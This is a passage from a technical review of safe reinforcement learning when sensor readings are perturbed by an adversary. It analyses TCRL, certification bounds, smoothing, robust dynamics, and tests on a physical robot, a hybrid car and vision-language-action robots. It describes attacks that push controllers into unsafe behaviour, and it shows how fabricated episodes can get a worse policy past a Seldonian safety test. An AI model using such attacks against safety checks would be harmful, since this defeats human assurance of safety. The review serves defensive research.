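All of these results are less certain because there is only one policy per setting, especially on Drone-Run. The five ADV-PPOL(MR) policies in the first comparison had a mean clean return of 226 there with a standard deviation of 74, so some probably flew much faster than others. On Car-Circle, the three policies trained on perturbed readings all had costs between 65 and 72, so one unlucky policy is unlikely to explain them.

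The later results support the claim that adversarial training stops working beyond its training budget more strongly than the claim that smoothness training is safer. The missing test is to run MC, MR and the demonstration-based search on the same released policies, at both ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.10. Fan and colleagues also tested the defended policies at 0.05 and 0.20, but their table gives results only for 0.10. They also left Car-Run, where adversarial training had done best, out of their defence tests.

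Training on perturbed readings can still help with sensor noise. Under random perturbations on Car-Circle, the policies trained this way had costs of 0.1 to 15, against 48 for the ordinary policy. On Drone-Run, the SA-PPOL(MC) policy that had no cost had a clean return of 553, compared with 1137 for the ordinary policy, so smoothness there came with a loss of about half the task performance.

### TCRL's worst-case cost critic

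Xu and colleagues' method, TCRL, trains a critic to predict the highest future cost that any allowed perturbation could produce, and applies the cost limit to that prediction. They aim to avoid depending on one search for perturbations during training.

The critic needs to know which actions a perturbation could induce. For each state, a technique called convex relaxation passes the whole ε-ball through the policy network layer by layer and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the action. If the throttle could really vary between 0.30 and 0.42, the bounds might be 0.27 and 0.45. The interval always contains the true range but may be wider. With Ω(s′) for the set of actions possible in the next state, the critic should learn to predict:

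worst-case cost = c + γ × the largest Q_c(s′, a′) for any a′ in Ω(s′)

The paper defines the critic using the largest predicted future cost, but the loss it gives for training the critic uses the smallest. This can change whether the predicted cost meets the limit. Suppose the current step costs 1, γ is 0.99, and a perturbation could induce either of two actions, with predicted future costs of 2 and 7. The maximum gives 1 + 0.99 × 7 = 7.93, which exceeds a limit of 5. The minimum gives 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, which satisfies it. A critic trained on the minimum would estimate costs as if later perturbations reduced them.

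The proof in the appendix also uses a minimum, and has the symbol for reward where the one for cost should be. The worst case for reward is the minimum, so the formulas were probably adapted from a reward-only method. The proof holds despite the mistake because it shows only that repeated updates settle on a single answer, which is true with either a maximum or a minimum. The wider action interval makes the predicted cost too high with a maximum, which errs on the side of safety, but too low with a minimum. The paper says that it obtains a lower bound.

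The pseudocode, however, selects the worst action for the next state. Removing the critic also raised the cost in all four tasks, for example from 1.56 to 27.6 on Ball-Run. Both points suggest that the experiments used the maximum, but anyone reimplementing TCRL from the printed loss would get the wrong critic.

Even with the maximum, the critic does not model temporal coupling. The set Ω(s′) depends on the current ε-ball and not on the previous error, so it includes sudden jumps that a coupled perturbation could not make. The critic's prediction is therefore conservative for coupled perturbations but not specific to them.

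### TCRL's two reward constraints

TCRL also constrains the sequence of rewards in two ways. The first constraint limits the average correlation between rewards at different steps within a time window. The second limits how quickly the spread of recent rewards changes. TCRL measures that spread by sorting the rewards in the window into equal bins and calculating their entropy, which is zero when they all fall into one bin. If one of four rewards then moves to another bin, the entropy rises to −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56, which would exceed a limit of 0.3 on the change.

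Xu and colleagues argue that predictable rewards help an adversary learn the reward function from past data and plan ahead. But the perturbations in their own experiments do not work this way. Those that target reward or cost use critics, which score actions without any record of recent rewards.

Removing the two reward constraints lowered the return under temporally coupled perturbations by 8 to 29 per cent. It had little effect on safety, since the mean cost stayed below 3 in every task and fell to zero in two. The worst-case critic seems to keep the cost low, while the constraints offset some of the caution it adds to the policy. The experiments do not establish why the constraints have this effect.

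### How TCRL compares with ADV-PPOL

Each cell in the table gives the result for ADV-PPOL(MC), then for TCRL. The change in clean return is relative to ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Change in clean return | Cost under MC | Cost under coupled perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | −31% / −17% | 8.58 / 15.56 | 25.32 / 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | −11% / −9% | 4.58 / 6.62 | 29.32 / 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | −12% / −8% | 2.74 / 7.58 | 2.80 / 2.38 |
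| Car-Run | −6% / −7% | 0.44 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.18 |

In every task, ADV-PPOL(MC) had the lower cost under MC and TCRL had the lower cost under coupled perturbations, though the differences under coupling were negligible on the two car tasks. TCRL exceeded a cost limit of 5 under MC in three tasks, although its critic is meant to cover the worst case within the same ε-ball. TCRL has a clearer advantage in clean return, which it reduced less than ADV-PPOL(MC) did in three of the four tasks.

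The coupled test may also have been too weak against TCRL. The test is meant to lower a combined score, the return minus a small weight times the cost, and an exact search could never raise that score. But TCRL's return rose in all four tasks, for instance from 760 to 900 on Car-Run, with hardly any cost. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to a cautious policy that does better under attack, which does not explain why a search for low reward found higher reward. On Car-Run and Ball-Run the rise is much larger than the standard deviations, so the search clearly failed to lower the score, and a better search might have found higher costs.

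### Newer training methods

Most of the newer work, including the two papers described here, aims to preserve reward and has no separate safety cost. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers have to find a fixed smoothness weight such as β by trial and error, just as they do a fixed penalty on cost. Their method instead adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the policy is not robust enough and lowering it when it is. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) trains against perturbed observations with an algorithm that reuses old experience.

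Other methods keep the cost limit but assume accurate observations. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires a policy to satisfy its constraints under the worst-case behaviour of the environment, such as an unexpectedly slippery floor. RAMU and SPiDR, the two robust safe methods in the library that Chen and colleagues released, also target changes in the environment.

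The adjustable weight β would be easy to adapt to a cost limit κ. Training could raise β whenever the cost under perturbation exceeds κ. Smoothness regularisation would then use the perturbed cost, which SA-PPOL does not measure.

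## Can the cost limit be guaranteed under perturbation?

A guarantee has to cover every reading in the ε-ball at every step, so trying a thousand perturbations without seeing a violation is a good test but doesn't guarantee the cost limit. Checking the readings one by one is impractical even for a small robot. The body of the car in Bullet-Safety-Gym is described by seven numbers, so trying ten values of each would mean 10 million readings for a single state, and the worst reading could still lie between two of them. The proofs so far apply to short episodes, simple systems or very small errors.

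### What the exact MC perturbation would prove

A policy that stays within the cost limit under the exact MC perturbation is safe under every perturbation of the same size, as Liu and colleagues claim. For any other allowed perturbation ν:

C(π∘ν) ≤ C(π∘ν_MC) ≤ κ

To guarantee the limit, the evaluator would have to show that the policy's cost stays within it under the maximum-cost (MC) attack. This covers every allowed perturbation only if the attack finds the true maximum, because an approximate search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost. For example, if the search finds a perturbation with a cost of 3 but the worst one has a cost of 40, the policy passes a limit of 5 even though it is unsafe.

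Liu and colleagues give a weaker result for MR. If a policy's cost stays within the limit under exact MR, no allowed perturbation can make the policy tempting, because its return under MR is then at most the best safe return and no other allowed perturbation gives a higher return than MR does. But even an exact MR test would not prove safety, since a policy can be unsafe without being tempting, like the car that spins on the spot outside its safe zone.

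Even exact MC would limit only the average cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to turn such a limit into a limit on the chance of any violation. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, a hundredth of the usual 5, keeps that probability to at most 5 per cent. This limit can also reject policies that meet the 5 per cent target. For example, a policy that has 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 1,000 averages 0.1 and fails, although 99.9 per cent of its episodes have none. With discounting, the conversion is only approximate, but the error shrinks as γ approaches 1.

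### The episode bound

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound that needs no search. For a policy that meets the limit on clean inputs:

C(π∘ν) ≤ κ + 2LεC_m × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

- L is the policy's smoothness constant. When a reading changes by some distance, the policy's action probabilities change by at most L times that distance.
- C_m is the largest cost of a single step.
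- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of a discounted episode, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.
- p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step.

With γ = 0.99, C_m = 1, L = 1, ε = 0.05 and p = 1, the allowed increase over κ is:

2 × 0.05 × (100 + 1,980) × (1 + 99) = 20,800

A policy that breaks a rule on every step has a discounted cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the product Lε is below about 0.0025.

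Much of this excess comes from the proof, and a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Imagine running the clean and the perturbed policy side by side, with the same start and the same chance events. If their action probabilities differ by at most Lε, we can pair their random draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − Lε at each step. Their costs are identical until the first difference, and afterwards differ by at most C_m per step. Adding up the steps gives:

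increase ≤ C_m × [1/(1 − γ) − (1 − Lε)/(1 − γ(1 − Lε))]

| Lε | Increase allowed by Liu and colleagues' bound | Increase allowed by the paired-run bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,800 | 84 |
| 0.01 | 992 | 50 |
| 0.0025 | 99.5 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 27.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.0002 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Even the tighter bound is of little use at realistic error sizes. In an earlier example, a car's throttle changed by 0.5 per unit change in the reading. If the throttle also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, L is about 2. For a policy with no clean cost, the paired-run bound then guarantees a limit of 5 only for ε up to about 0.00026, roughly 190 times smaller than the 0.05 used in the car tests. The bound is even weaker for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, because any change in its action, however small, counts as a complete change in its probabilities.

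L and ε appear in the formula only as a product, so halving the policy's sensitivity to its input (L) helps as much as halving the sensor error (ε). Longer episodes make a guarantee much harder to obtain. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the highest possible cost but multiplies the increase the formula allows by almost eight, to 163,200.

Liu and colleagues also cite p as a reason for a policy to stay far from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but this bound gives it little support. In the example, p adds at most 1 to a bracketed expression of about 100, and the maximum of p over all states depends on the task, so the policy cannot lower that maximum.

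Both bounds assume the worst outcome as soon as the perturbed action differs from the clean one, even if the throttle is only 0.01 too high. Tighter guarantees require information about which actions an error can cause and which states those actions lead to.

| Approach | What it requires | What it can guarantee | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action sets with tree search | Policy network, deterministic simulator, known start | No unsafe state within a fixed number of steps | 5 to 15 steps of simulated driving |
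| Worst-case cost function | Policy network and an exact solution | Expected cost within the limit | Simulated cars and balls, with a learned estimate only |
| Reachability analysis | Model of the dynamics, bound on the error | No unsafe state, sometimes for any episode length | Mostly systems with few variables |
| Safety filter | Model of the dynamics, bound on the error | The filtered controller stays in a safe set | Systems with well-understood dynamics and sensors |
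| Smoothing | Random noise on every reading, limit on the total error | A bound on return or on the probability of an event | Mostly return |

### Following every action an error can cause

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify that a simulated car reaches no unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. One network estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and another chooses an action from those positions. Their method works as follows:

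1. For a given ε, it calculates a box that contains every position estimate a perturbed image could produce.
2. It finds every action the policy might choose for estimates in that box.
3. It simulates each of those actions and repeats the calculation from the state that follows.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it accepts this ε and tries a larger one.

Suppose the car brakes at every step for any error up to 1/255 of the brightness range, so the tree has one branch. At 2/255, an error on the third step might make the car keep its speed, which adds a second branch. If that branch ends in a collision, the certified ε is 1/255.

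The calculation may include actions that no real error could cause, which can make the certified ε too small but never too large. For errors limited separately in each pixel, Wu and colleagues compute the boxes by convex relaxation, the layer-by-layer method that TCRL also uses.

The guarantee is stricter than a cost limit, since a single unsafe step counts as failure. To allow some cost, a designer could add up the costs along each branch and take the highest total. Wu and colleagues leave reward out of the worst case because they expect attacks to be rare and argue that safety matters far more than efficiency when one occurs.

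The certificates covered horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in three driving scenarios, with at most 500 states explored per tree. The search stayed small because most errors did not change the action. At 15 steps, it visited fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible states. Neither ordinary policies nor policies with standard adversarial training received meaningful certificates. But episodes in the Run and Circle tasks last 100 to 300 steps. If errors could cause even two different actions at each step, a 300-step tree would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ branches. The robots in these tasks also choose from a continuous range of actions, which a tree cannot list.

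TCRL's worst-case cost critic does not need the tree. It takes the maximum cost over the actions that a perturbation could cause. For a deterministic policy, an exact solution would give an upper bound on the expected cost under every allowed perturbation. But Xu and colleagues train a network to approximate that solution, and without a bound on the network's error, its output is only an estimate and cannot guarantee the cost limit.

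### Reachable sets and safety filters

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states at once. Take the earlier car that closes a tenth of the gap between its speed reading and its target at each step, with sensor errors of up to 0.05. If u is the highest speed it could have now, the highest speed it could have next is:

0.9u + 0.1 × (target + 0.05)

With a target of 1.48, this upper limit soon passes 1.5, as in the earlier example. With a target of 1.44, a car that starts between 1.39 and 1.49 can never leave that range, regardless of the errors or the length of the episode. One line of arithmetic is enough to prove this guarantee because the dynamics are simple and exactly known.

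Wu and colleagues note that most work of this kind assumes low-dimensional systems and inputs. Newer methods can handle input from cameras and similar sensors, but they rely on further assumptions, such as that the model of the environment is accurate or that the robot stays close to situations in its training data.

A safety filter applies the same idea while the robot is running. It checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The designer then doesn't need to prove anything about the neural network, but the filter must allow for errors in its readings. If the speed reading is 1.46 and the error can be 0.05, the true speed may be 1.51, which is over the limit of 1.5. A filter that ignores this error would let the car continue, so the filter has to hold the reading at or below 1.45. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Dean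 and colleagues design filters with such an allowance, called measurement-robust control barrier functions.

A filter alone does not guarantee the cost limit. Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive car had a speed filter and still broke the speed limit under perturbation. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* that filters often need extra assumptions about the dynamics.

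### Certificates from random noise

Smoothing deliberately adds random noise to every reading. If the noise is much larger than the error, the noisy readings look much the same with or without the error, so the probability of any outcome can change only by a limited amount. Let q be the probability that an episode of the noisy policy exceeds the cost limit without an error, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and B the total size of the errors over the episode. Applied to this event, the standard formula is:

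highest probability under perturbation = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An error of size ε at each of H steps gives B = ε√H, so the certificate weakens as episodes get longer (*Breaking the Barrier*, 2024).

Suppose that 50 noisy episodes of 200 steps all stay within the limit, which puts q at no more than 5.8 per cent. With ε = 0.05, B is 0.71. At a noise level of σ = 0.2, the formula gives an upper bound of 97.5 per cent on the share of perturbed episodes that exceed the limit. Lowering that bound to 50 per cent requires σ = 0.45, nine times ε. This version limits the combined error across all coordinates to ε. If each of seven coordinates can instead be wrong by 0.05, the same 50 per cent bound requires σ = 1.19.

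Noise that large can cause the violations it is meant to rule out. With σ = 0.45 and no other error, the car that holds its speed reading at 1.48 and can change speed instantly would break the limit of 1.5 on about 48 per cent of steps. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024) also warns that smoothing a controller may not preserve its stability.

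Most published certificates of this kind concern reward, and a lower bound on return does not limit the safety cost. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) derives a lower bound on expected return, and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) derives one for an objective that gives more weight to bad outcomes.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) comes closer. For three PPO-Lagrangian controllers, it certifies a bound on the probability that the robot incurs no cost before it reaches its first goal or 500 steps pass. However, the certificate covers changes to the proposed actions, totaling at most 0.02 over the whole run, and explicitly excludes perturbed observations. In most of the certified successes, the robot never reached the goal, so the certificate shows little about whether a robot can be both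 safe and useful.

### Wrong dynamics instead of wrong readings

Robust constrained Markov decision processes address a different problem, in which the policy sees the true state but the world behaves differently from the simulator. The designer specifies a set of possible dynamics, and the policy must satisfy:

maximise the lowest R(π) over all dynamics in the set, subject to the highest C(π) over the set being at most κ

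An exact solution keeps the expected cost within the limit under all the possible dynamics in the uncertainty set. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) takes this approach to constrained problems. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out the theory for reward alone and describes the set as all dynamics that are plausible given the available data.

Sometimes a sensor error has the same effect as a change in dynamics. A car whose speed sensor reads 0.05 too low drives at 1.53 instead of 1.48, just as it would if its motor delivered 3.4 per cent more speed than expected. A guarantee that holds for a set of dynamics including such a motor would also cover this error. But no small change in a car's physics has the same effect as mistaking a red light for a green one, so a guarantee about dynamics does not in general extend to errors in observations.

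Queeney and colleagues define their set by how far the next state can shift from the one the simulator produced. During training, they apply these shifts only when calculating the critics' targets, so the robot never experiences them. In tests on five simulated tasks with altered physical properties, policies trained with shifts averaging 2 per cent of each movement met the cost limit in 87 per cent of cases, against 51 per cent for standard safe learning. Their average cost was about a third as high, and their average reward was 6 per cent higher. The failures in the other 13 per cent of cases are consistent with the theory, because some test worlds may lie outside the set and neural networks only approximate the exact solution.

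The Lagrangian method is also less reliable here. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* constructs a two-state problem in which the best result from adjusting the penalty weight differs from the true constrained optimum. The mixture of policies A and B shows one way this can happen. When the dynamics are known, a single policy that chooses at random in each state can reproduce the mixture. The right probabilities depend on the dynamics, so there may be no single policy that reproduces the mixture in every possible world. The paper's alternative improves reward while the worst-case constraints hold and otherwise tries to reduce the violation. The paper proves that this method converges, but tests it only on a grid world and a simple car on a hill.

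### Guarantees that depend on the training data

Seldonian methods offer a statistical guarantee. They start from recorded episodes of an existing policy and replace it only if a safety test shows, with a confidence such as 95 per cent, that the new policy performs at least as well. The designer can choose any measure of performance, including safety.

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked how many fabricated episodes it would take for a worse policy to pass a safety test. The test weights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten recorded actions, the episode's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An attacker can therefore invent an episode with a very large weight and a perfect score.

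Ozisik and Thomas added such episodes to 1,500 genuine ones in a grid world and a diabetes simulation. When the test rescaled the weights by their total, one fabricated episode was enough in both. Without rescaling, it took 49. The size of the test's safety margin explains that number. With n genuine and k fabricated episodes and a confidence of 95 per cent, the fabricated ones outweigh the margin roughly when:

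k / (n + k) > √(ln 20 / (2(n + k)))

For n = 1,500, the inequality first holds at k = 49. The largest possible weight multiplies both sides and cancels out, so the two tasks gave the same number despite being very different.

The remedy, Panacea, caps the weights. In the diabetes simulation, one setting raised the number of fabricated episodes needed to mislead the test from 1 to 65. The designer has to supply an upper limit on how many episodes are corrupt, and a lower cap makes the test more likely to keep the old policy. Panacea protects only against corruption in the data used to approve a policy. If a sensor drifts after approval, the policy receives readings those data did not represent, and the guarantee no longer applies.

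## Do the results hold outside simulated robots?

Nearly all the measurements so far come from simulators. Fan and colleagues also tried their demonstration-based perturbation on a physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle that drove itself around an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under this perturbation and in none of five runs with random noise of the same size.

### A small robot on an indoor track

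The policy learned on the robot itself, using PPO-Lagrangian. It reads a 128-number code for the camera image, plus the measured forward speed and yaw rate (how fast the robot is turning), and sets the throttle and steering. Each run starts from the same place and lasts up to 300 steps. With v for the speed in metres per second, each step brings:

reward = min(1, v / 0.36), minus 10 if the robot leaves the track

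cost = 1 if v is above 0.36 or the yaw rate is above 0.85 radians per second, and 0 otherwise

In training, the policy was allowed to break the speed rule on up to 5 per cent of steps, and the finished policy broke it on 4.2 per cent. Fan and colleagues added the turning rule only when they scored the runs. They set its threshold at a yaw rate that the unperturbed policy exceeds on about one step in 20, so even unperturbed runs have a mean cost of 9.0 per cent.

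A run ended when the robot left the track, and its cost is the share of the 300 steps that were violations or that the robot never drove. These are the results at ε = 0.1:

| Perturbation | Access to the policy's internals | Runs that left the track | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Demonstration-based | None | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
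| MAD on a substitute network, squared action difference | None | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| MAD on a substitute network, Kullback–Leibler divergence | None | 6 of 15 | 30.8% |
| Search for high predicted cost | Cost critic | 3 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Demonstration-based, with the real policy's gradients | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| MAD with the real policy's gradients, squared action difference | Gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

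The robot stayed on the track in all five runs with random noise, but so few runs are consistent with an exit rate of up to 45 per cent. With the demonstration-based perturbation, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs. If the two were equally dangerous, the chance of all five random-noise runs being among the seven that stayed on the track would be about 1 in 2,000. When Fan and colleagues doubled ε to 0.2 and used the policy's gradients, the robot left the track in all nine runs, compared with none of nine under random noise.

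A low battery is unlikely to explain why the robot left the track, because the robot stayed on it in the unperturbed run that ended each session. The team did not interleave the conditions, though, so a low battery could explain some of the differences between the searches.

The perturbation changed the encoder's output rather than the camera image. This represents an attacker who has broken into the robot's perception software, not glare, a dirty lens or a misleading sign beside the track. Perhaps no real image would produce the altered output. The perturbation also changed the speed reading. If that reading is in metres per second, an error of 0.1 is 28 per cent of the speed limit, which is large for a speed sensor.

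### Did the robot keep its reward?

Fan and colleagues do not report the return of the physical runs, but their reward formula puts an upper bound on it. Under the demonstration-based perturbation, the median run lasted 93 steps. A robot that leaves the track then earns at most 93 − 10 = 83, out of a possible 300 for a full run. The unperturbed robot would earn more than 83 if it averaged more than about 0.10 metres per second. It almost certainly did, since it exceeded 0.36 on some steps. The return therefore fell sharply in most runs, and the failure would have been visible to anyone watching the robot.

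The cost also comes mostly from the exits. At ε = 0.2, the median run with the policy's gradients lasted 35 steps, leaving 265 of the 300 steps (88.3 per cent) undriven. The mean cost was 88.4 per cent, so speeding and sharp turns before the exit can have added very little.

The robot can also gain little reward by exceeding the speed limit, because the reward stops increasing at 0.36 metres per second, where speed violations begin. Driving faster helps only by making the robot less likely to dip below that speed. In the simulated Run tasks, by contrast, every increase in speed brings more reward. The physical test shows that targeted errors can make a real robot fail when random errors of the same size do not. To show high reward alongside high safety cost, a test with the same robot would need to reward speeds above the limit and report the return and violations of runs that stay on the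 track.

### Fuel and battery charge in a hybrid car

A policy controlling a hybrid car can score well while breaking a rule by running down the battery to save fuel. Yan and Sun (2024), in *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, studied this problem on a simulated Toyota hybrid following a standard European driving cycle of 10.93 km. The policy takes the battery's state of charge and the car's speed as inputs and sets the engine power. Its reward is minus the grams of fuel burned.

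The constraint keeps the charge inside an allowed band. The band starts at a single balance point, widens during the trip and narrows back to that point at the end, so the car cannot finish with a depleted battery. At each step, the cost is the distance between the charge and the nearest edge of the band, or zero if the charge is inside it. The total cost therefore reflects both how far the charge strays outside the band and how long it stays there.

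Yan and Sun applied the five perturbations that Liu and colleagues had used (random noise, MC, MR, MAD and AMAD) with ε = 0.015. They trained four policies with each of seven methods and tested them for 50 episodes. Each cell gives grams of fuel, then cost:

| Training | No perturbation | Random noise | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian | 334.1 / 3.83 | 334.4 / 3.85 | 333.8 / 5.27 | 329.8 / 10.31 |
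| Random noise | 345.0 / 1.61 | 346.2 / 1.55 | 344.9 / 2.52 | 351.8 / 6.02 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 341.6 / 2.68 | 343.1 / 2.56 | 343.6 / 3.25 | 343.0 / 6.17 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 340.6 / 1.57 | 340.8 / 1.55 | 341.1 / 2.63 | 337.0 / 3.43 |
| SA-PPOL | 324.3 / 30.14 | 324.4 / 29.62 | 318.9 / 33.82 | 313.8 / 43.77 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 316.0 / 23.82 | 316.7 / 23.54 | 316.3 / 25.96 | 307.6 / 35.26 |

For the ordinary policies, MR cut fuel use by 1.3 per cent and multiplied the safety cost by 2.7. The fuel saving may have come from the battery. MAD had the opposite effect, raising fuel use to 335.6 grams and lowering the safety cost to 2.57, while AMAD changed neither by much. This matches the pattern in the Run tasks. The rise in safety cost under MR is less certain than the fall in fuel use, because the rise is only about 1.8 standard errors if most of the variation is between the four training runs.

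Random noise had almost no effect on the ordinary policies. Yan and Sun acknowledge that, of the five perturbations, only random noise resembles what happens in today's cars. They suggest that the targeted perturbations could become realistic if the controller ran in the cloud and an attacker could alter the readings on their way to it.

Adversarial training again kept the cost low with only a small loss of reward, using about 2 per cent more fuel. The smoothness methods did much worse than they had on simulated robots. SA-PPOL(MR), which the table omits, failed to learn, with a mean fuel use of 1,114 grams. The other two used less fuel than the ordinary policies, but their costs were six to eight times as high even without a perturbation. Yan and Sun count them among the six methods that solve the problem, which is hard to accept because the cost is supposed to be close to zero.

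The study extends the results from simulated robots to another kind of simulated machine. The paper does not explain how it scales the charge and speed readings. An ε of 0.015 would be 1.5 percentage points of charge if charge is a fraction, but only about 0.05 km/h if speed is in metres per second.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained one with a Lagrangian method and separate safety costs. The simulated robot moves through houses to find objects, pick them up, or do both. It incurs costs for five kinds of violation, including colliding with things it has already seen, knocking over fragile items and touching dangerous equipment.

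They then froze the policy and changed the colours of the rooms, the lighting and the materials of the objects. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task, then the mean cost:

| Change | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.98 |
| Colour | 80.4% / 3.10 | 90.2% / 1.82 | 60.2% / 15.34 |
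| Lighting | 83.3% / 2.49 | 92.8% / 0.69 | 60.5% / 8.52 |
| Material | 83.9% / 2.98 | 91.6% / 0.64 | 65.3% / 8.24 |
| All three | 81.7% / 3.21 | 90.3% / 0.41 | 58.9% / 12.50 |

When the robot had to find an object, the changes raised the safety cost by 34 to 73 per cent but lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The team had set the cost limit at a fifth of the cost of FLaRe, a version trained only for task success, which makes the limit about 2.3 on this task. The policy stayed within the limit on familiar images and exceeded it under all four changes, though it still completed the task in more than 80 per cent of runs.

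Zhang and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that SafeVLA's safety benefits largely survive the visual changes. This is true relative to FLaRe's safety cost of 12.4 on unaltered images. But they did not test FLaRe under the changes, so the results do not show whether constrained training made the policy less sensitive to them.

The paper reports no standard deviations for the safety costs, and some of the differences may be due to chance. Changing colour alone raised the cost of the pick-up task almost fivefold, but changing colour, lighting and material together barely raised it. The paper gives two costs for the combined find-and-pick-up task with unaltered inputs, 8.98 in the comparison above and 8.08 elsewhere. Measured against 8.08, lighting and material changes would raise the cost slightly instead of lowering it.

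In a second test, also on finding an object, the team altered the instructions or the images:

| Change | Success rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Synonyms | 74.9% | 2.51 |
| Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.96 |
| Garbled instruction | 29.6% | 2.55 |
| Changed order | 19.5% | 1.29 |
| Flipped image | 62.8% | 3.54 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0% | 2.64 |

Five of the six changes pushed the cost over 2.3, although Zhang and colleagues say that the policy does not become unsafe even when the instructions confuse it. The clearest case is rewriting the sentence, which more than doubled the cost but lowered the success rate by less than 4 points. With the order changed, the robot usually failed but its cost fell, possibly because runs ended early. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which also tests SafeVLA policies, reports episode length alongside cost for this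 reason, but the SafeVLA results do not include episode length.

The version trained only for task success fared far worse with synonyms. Its success rate fell from 82 to 57 per cent, and its cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5. Constrained training therefore seems to reduce the harm from unfamiliar wording, even though it does not keep the policy within its cost limit.

None of these changes came from a search for the most harmful image or sentence, so the worst-case costs could be higher.

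### A second test of SafeVLA

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compares SafeVLA with its own training method under new colours and lighting. ShieldVLA trains a critic to predict whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current situation. It then trains the robot to pursue reward in situations the critic classifies as safe and to restore safety in the others.

The table gives results with the original colour and lighting, then with both changed. All three tasks are simulated, including the one with a small TurtleBot robot.

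| Task | SafeVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA success | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 34% → 30% | 14.6 → 22.7 | 54% → 51% | 6.9 → 10.7 |
| Household navigation | 59% → 56% | 1.82 → 3.27 | 68% → 70% | 1.44 → 0.77 |
| Household find and pick up | 34% → 30% | 8.98 → 12.66 | 49% → 45% | 5.50 → 7.18 |

Here a run counts as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations, so we can't tell from the success rate how often the robot reached its goal unsafely. Successful runs have no cost by definition, so all of SafeVLA's cost in household navigation comes from unsuccessful runs. These runs became slightly more common, and their average cost rose from about 4.4 to 7.4.

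SafeVLA's costs under the combined changes are close to those in the original paper, which adds some confidence that the increase is real. ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every condition, but its cost still rose by about half on TurtleBot navigation and by about a third on the find-and-pick-up task.

Tayal and Nambi attribute ShieldVLA's improvement in household navigation to its critic, which they say becomes more cautious when the images are unfamiliar and steers the robot away from danger. This does not fit their design, because they use the critic only to guide training, not when the robot is tested. The improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear.

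There is even less physical evidence for these models. Zhang and colleagues put a SafeVLA policy on a two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They provide videos but no success rate or safety cost, with or without a perturbation. Their software also converted the camera images into object positions before the policy received them, which removed much of the visual variation introduced in the simulated tests.

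Task success alone would be a poor substitute for those missing costs, because a robot can succeed often and still behave unsafely, even when its inputs are unaltered. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluated 15 policies that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of tabletop tasks on average and found safety violations in 18 to 28 per cent of their episodes.

### Language models with separate reward and cost

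Some language models learn from a similar split between reward and cost. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, using human comparisons for both. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With x for the prompt, y for the answer, r for helpfulness and c for harm, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective as:

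maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to the average of c(x, y) being at most κ

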